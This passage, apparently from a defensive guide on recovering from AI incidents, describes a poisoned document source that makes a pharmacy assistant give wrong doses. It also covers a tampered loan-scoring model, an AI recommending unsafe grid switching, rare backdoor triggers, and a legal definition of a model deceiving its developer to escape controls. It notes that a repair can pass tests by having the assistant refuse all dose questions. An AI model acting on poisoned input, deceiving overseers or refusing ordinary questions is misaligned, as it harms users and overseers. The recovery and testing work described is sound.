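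The pharmacy's search found the wrong dose in 218 conversations and could not read another 80, so the pharmacy has up to 298 customers to contact. Staff should telephone those most at risk first, such as people who have already collected the medicine. The message has to name the medicine, give the correct dose and explain what to do after taking too much. A general notice that the pharmacy "resolved a technical issue" would leave customers with the wrong instructions. A pharmacist should approve the wording, and the assistant should not send the message unsupervised.

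Wrong decisions are harder to correct than wrong messages. Suppose a lender's scoring model assessed 6,000 loan applications during a month in which an attacker had altered it. The lender can run the same applications through the restored model. If 140 results change, 110 from refusal to approval and 30 from approval to refusal, people can review those cases. The lender can offer the 110 applicants a new decision, although some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. It may have no right to withdraw the 30 loans, because the borrowers did nothing wrong and have already spent the money.

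Thapa and colleagues describe how such errors can spread through an electricity grid. In their scenario, an attacker compromises a document source or update used by an AI assistant, which then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts it. The action may change protection settings and put more stress on neighbouring systems, while other tools reuse the same false information. Switching off the assistant would leave those changes in place. Engineers would have to find every setting changed on its advice and check it against an independent source.

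Some effects can't be fully undone. If an attacker has already read messages, the organisation can still change any passwords in them, warn the people they mention and ask any innocent recipients to delete them.

Staff should mark a false record as corrected and link it to the right version rather than delete it, because auditors and investigators may need to know what a doctor or loan officer saw at the time. CoSAI suggests using material from incidents to train more resistant models, and a model trained on a record of a wrong dose that isn't marked as false could learn the error again.

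### Keeping a critical service running by hand

A shop can close its chatbot for a weekend, but a hospital or a power company may have to keep providing the same service throughout the repair. CoSAI's recovery plan includes activating an alternative system and deciding which functions to restore first. Thapa and colleagues call for safe fallback methods and for limits on what an AI system can do on its own.

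Staff can rarely handle as many requests as the AI system they are replacing. Suppose the pharmacy's AI assistant normally answers 600 questions a day, 150 of them about doses, and three pharmacists can each answer 60. Together they can answer 180, which covers the dose questions and leaves room for 30 other urgent ones. A fixed web page can give opening hours and delivery information, and other customers will have to wait. Without these priorities, the pharmacists might spend the morning answering questions about delivery times while someone waits to ask about an overdose.

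The fallback also needs a separate source of information. If pharmacists look up the dose in the same document store that gave the assistant the wrong one, they will repeat the mistake, and their answer will carry more authority than the assistant's. A second AI model that reads the same documents has the same weakness. The pharmacy could instead use the manufacturer's printed leaflets or a separately maintained database.

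Adding human approval to the AI system is a weaker fallback than it seems. In the grid scenario, a human operator approved the unsafe action because it looked consistent with procedure. A reviewer without time or independent evidence will approve most plausible recommendations. Requiring the reviewer to look up the critical value before seeing the model's answer helps, although it takes longer.

Staff who never do the work by hand become slow at it. A half-day exercise with the assistant switched off would show how many questions they can answer and whether they can still find the leaflets.

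### What a run of clean tests proves

An engineer can often check an ordinary software repair by rerunning the input that caused the fault. A language model's answers to the same input can vary, so checking its repair takes many trials.

The 3/*n* rule used in earlier examples is known as the rule of three, and it follows from a short calculation. If the system fails at a true rate *p*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

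*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3/*n* approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. A failure rate above 3/*n* would produce at least one failure in *n* trials more than 95% of the time.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence | Failures that rate would cause in 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | about 4,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 1,000 |
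| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |

After 300 clean trials, the pharmacy's assistant could still be giving the wrong dose 1% of the time. At 11 questions a day about the medicine, it would give one wrong answer every nine days.

The more often a failure occurred before the fix, the fewer trials it takes to show that the rate has fallen. With the false document, the assistant gave the wrong dose in 70% of test runs. If that rate had not changed, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would be about six in a million. But if an attack originally worked only 2% of the time, it would take about 150 trials in a row without a failure to reach 95% confidence that the rate had fallen.

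All trials since the last change to the system belong in the calculation, including any that fail. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A team that discards that result and starts a new batch of 300 is likely to get a batch without failures eventually, by chance, and mistake it for proof that the fix worked. If the true failure rate is 1%, each batch has a 5% chance of having no failures, and a team that tries ten batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one such batch.

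The rule also covers only the conditions the team tested. Asking one question 300 times shows how the assistant answers that question. Running 60 versions of the question five times each also gives 300 runs, but if each wording either always or never causes the error, the repeats add no information and the effective sample is 60. Up to 5% of wordings could then still fail. For a system used by many people, testing 300 different wordings once each is usually more informative.

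The tests should vary anything that might bring the failure back, such as the language, the length of the conversation, the user's permissions, the retrieved documents and the order of an agent's steps. CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack, running penetration tests and holding exercises in which specialists play the attacker. These exercises matter because a system that withstands old attacks in testing may still fail against new ones, at a rate those tests don't measure.

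A repair can also pass the attack tests by stopping the assistant from giving useful answers. For example, an assistant that refuses to discuss doses won't state a wrong one. The team should therefore run ordinary questions alongside the attacks and compare the share of correct, complete answers with the normal level.

### Watching the repaired system

Because tests can't cover every condition, Microsoft recommends a watch period after each of its three stages, with explicit criteria for ending it.

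A fixed number of days is a poor criterion by itself. The pharmacy gets about 11 questions a day on the affected medicine, so it would take four weeks to collect 300 live answers. A quiet week with only five such questions would add almost no evidence. It makes more sense to count relevant uses and set a minimum number of days as well. The pharmacy might close the incident when:

- a pharmacist has read 300 live answers about the medicine and found no wrong dose;
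- at least 28 days have passed without a confirmed complaint about the same error;
- the reference-set score has stayed in its normal range;
- refusals of dose questions have returned to their usual rate;
- nobody has tried to use the revoked keys for two weeks.

If a wrong dose appears on day 20, the pharmacy reopens the incident and sends dose questions to staff again. The count restarts after the next repair. Megas and colleagues likewise call for using criteria to declare the end of recovery and for completing the incident's documentation. Written criteria are useful because managers will be keen to announce that everything is back to normal.

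Extending live monitoring won't always show whether a fix worked. If a backdoor's trigger appears in one request in 100,000, the pharmacy, at 11 questions a day, could wait decades to see it. An attacker can also hold off until the extra monitoring ends. In such cases, confidence in the fix has to come mainly from replacing the model or closing the attacker's route, because a month without incidents adds little evidence.

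### When detection starts a legal clock

Some laws require an organisation to report an incident within a fixed time of learning about it. The deadline can arrive before the organisation knows whether the cause was an attack, so the procedure for declaring an incident should include a legal check.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law's narrow definition of an incident includes tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of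 control of a model that causes death or injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Few investigations will have found the cause by then, so these developers need a way to report what they know and add the rest later. Neither law would require a pharmacy or shop that only rents a model to report.

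The European Union's AI Act applies to a different group, the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess job applicants or rank emergency calls. A provider develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses it. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the rule, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

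| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |
| Death | 10 days after awareness |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days after awareness |

These are outer limits. In ordinary cases, the provider has to report immediately once it establishes that the AI system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. For a death, it has to report as soon as it suspects a causal link. Suppose an ambulance service learns on 3 May that its AI system gave an injured caller too low a priority, and that the delay caused serious harm. The provider has until 18 May to report, but if it finds a likely link on 8 May, it has to report then. If the caller died, the provider has until 13 May, or less time if it suspects a link sooner.

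These deadlines apply even if nobody has proved that there was an attacker. They can also start before the provider knows about the incident, because the article counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. An ambulance service that waits a week to tell its provider could use up nearly half of the provider's 15 days. Contracts should therefore require deployers to report serious incidents to the provider within hours. The provider may send an incomplete first report and finish it later.

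Article 73 also bars the provider, until it has informed the authorities, from any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears would be an obvious example. The restriction refers to investigations, and the same paragraph requires corrective action, so the provider can probably still shut the system down in an emergency. Saving an untouched copy of the system before making other changes would make a dispute less likely.

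Since July 2026, an amendment published by the Council of the EU (2026) has required some reports to go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly when one company developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it.

The start date of the reporting duty is less clear than the deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives it as 2 August 2026, which is the Act's general start date according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that a regulation in force since 27 July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The postponement names parts of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the reporting duty, read alone, already applies.

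But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys. Under the Council's text, the Act covers a high-risk system put on the market before those dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

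Together, these provisions suggest that no provider has to report under Article 73 before 2 December 2027. This is the more natural reading, but a provider with a serious incident today should get legal advice before relying on it. Official guidance is also unfinished. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the July amendments.

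For most organisations, older laws will matter sooner. CoSAI notes that an AI system that leaks personal data can trigger the GDPR, which is the EU's data protection law, and the breach-notification laws that all 50 US states have. The GDPR normally allows 72 hours to report a breach. If the hijacked email assistant forwarded a month of messages containing customers' details, that deadline would apply whether or not anyone classified the assistant as high-risk. The 72 hours start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so staff should record when they first learned of the leak and who knew.
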